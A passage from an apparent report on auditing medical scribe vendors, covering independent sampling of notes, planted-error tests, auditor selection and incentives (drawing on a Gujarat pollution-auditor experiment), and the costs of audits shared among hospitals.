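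> From January to June, a medical scribe compared every English-language note with the full recording before delivery, including notes that Example Scribes Ltd handled.

"The vendor maintains quality-assurance processes" is too vague to fail.

The auditor should then get the records directly. If the vendor supplies the list of notes to sample from, it can leave out the ones that nobody reviewed. The auditor can instead draw the sample from the hospitals' own lists of the notes they received. She should also read access logs and staffing records in the vendor's own systems rather than in exported copies.

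An outside auditor also has to design her own tests. IANS advises Delve's customers to get written confirmation that their auditors did this, and a hospital could ask any vendor's auditor for the same confirmation. The tests could include planted errors and expert rechecks like those a hospital can run itself. The auditor has an advantage over the hospital because she can see the vendor's whole operation, including its work for other customers.

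Subcontractors need the same tests. If a subcontractor refuses, the auditor should state prominently what share of the notes she couldn't examine. A report that covers 40% of the notes may still be useful, as long as nobody mistakes it for a report on all of them.

#### Who chooses the auditor?

Vendors usually choose and pay their own SOC 2 auditors. An auditor who finds too many problems may lose the client, while a reputation for quick, clean reports may attract others. Plante Moran's *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) argues that a report is valuable only if commercial relationships don't influence the auditor's scope, timing, evidence or conclusions. The incentive it describes is real, although Plante Moran sells audits and so has an interest in persuading buyers to avoid cheap ones.

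*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested a way to weaken this incentive. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors. About half of the factories in the study were instead assigned auditors at random. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone.

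A group of hospitals could copy most of this. The vendor would pay into a fund, the hospitals would pick the auditor and set the fee in advance, and a second team would recheck a small part of the work. The auditor should send her report to the hospitals and the vendor at the same time, so that the vendor can dispute a finding but can't remove it before the hospitals see it.

### The case for sharing the cost

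If an audit includes 200 planted errors at 15 minutes each and 600 rechecked notes at 10 minutes each, those checks would take 150 hours. If the records, subcontractors, interviews and report take another 150 hours, the audit would cost $45,000 at $150 an hour, an assumed rate for outside specialists.

For one hospital with 120,000 notes a year, the audit costs about 38 cents a note, more than three times the cost of the testing programme it could run itself. For a clinic with 5,000 notes, it costs $9 a note. But if 30 hospitals share the audit equally, each pays $1,500. For a vendor that delivers 70,000 notes a week, as Augmedix once did, the cost is just over a cent a note. The vendor also answers one set of questions instead of 30.

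Small vendors would find the audit harder to afford. One that delivers 50,000 notes a year would spend 90 cents a note on it, and might lose business to a larger rival with worse reviewers. Its customers could accept a smaller audit at first, with 60 planted errors and 150 rechecked notes, as long as the report gives the wider margin of error.

Customers who share an audit also share its mistakes. If the auditor overlooks a subcontractor, all 30 hospitals will be wrong about the same notes, and each may feel reassured because the other 29 accepted the report. As with pooled tests, each customer should keep running a few checks on its own notes.

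A yearly audit can miss changes made between audits. If it covers January to June and the vendor replaces its scribes in July, customers could rely for a year on a report that was accurate but is now out of date. The auditor could return unannounced once or twice between audits to plant 60 errors and check the access logs. At 15 minutes an error plus a day for the logs, each visit would take about 23 hours and cost around $3,500, or less than $120 for each of the 30 hospitals.
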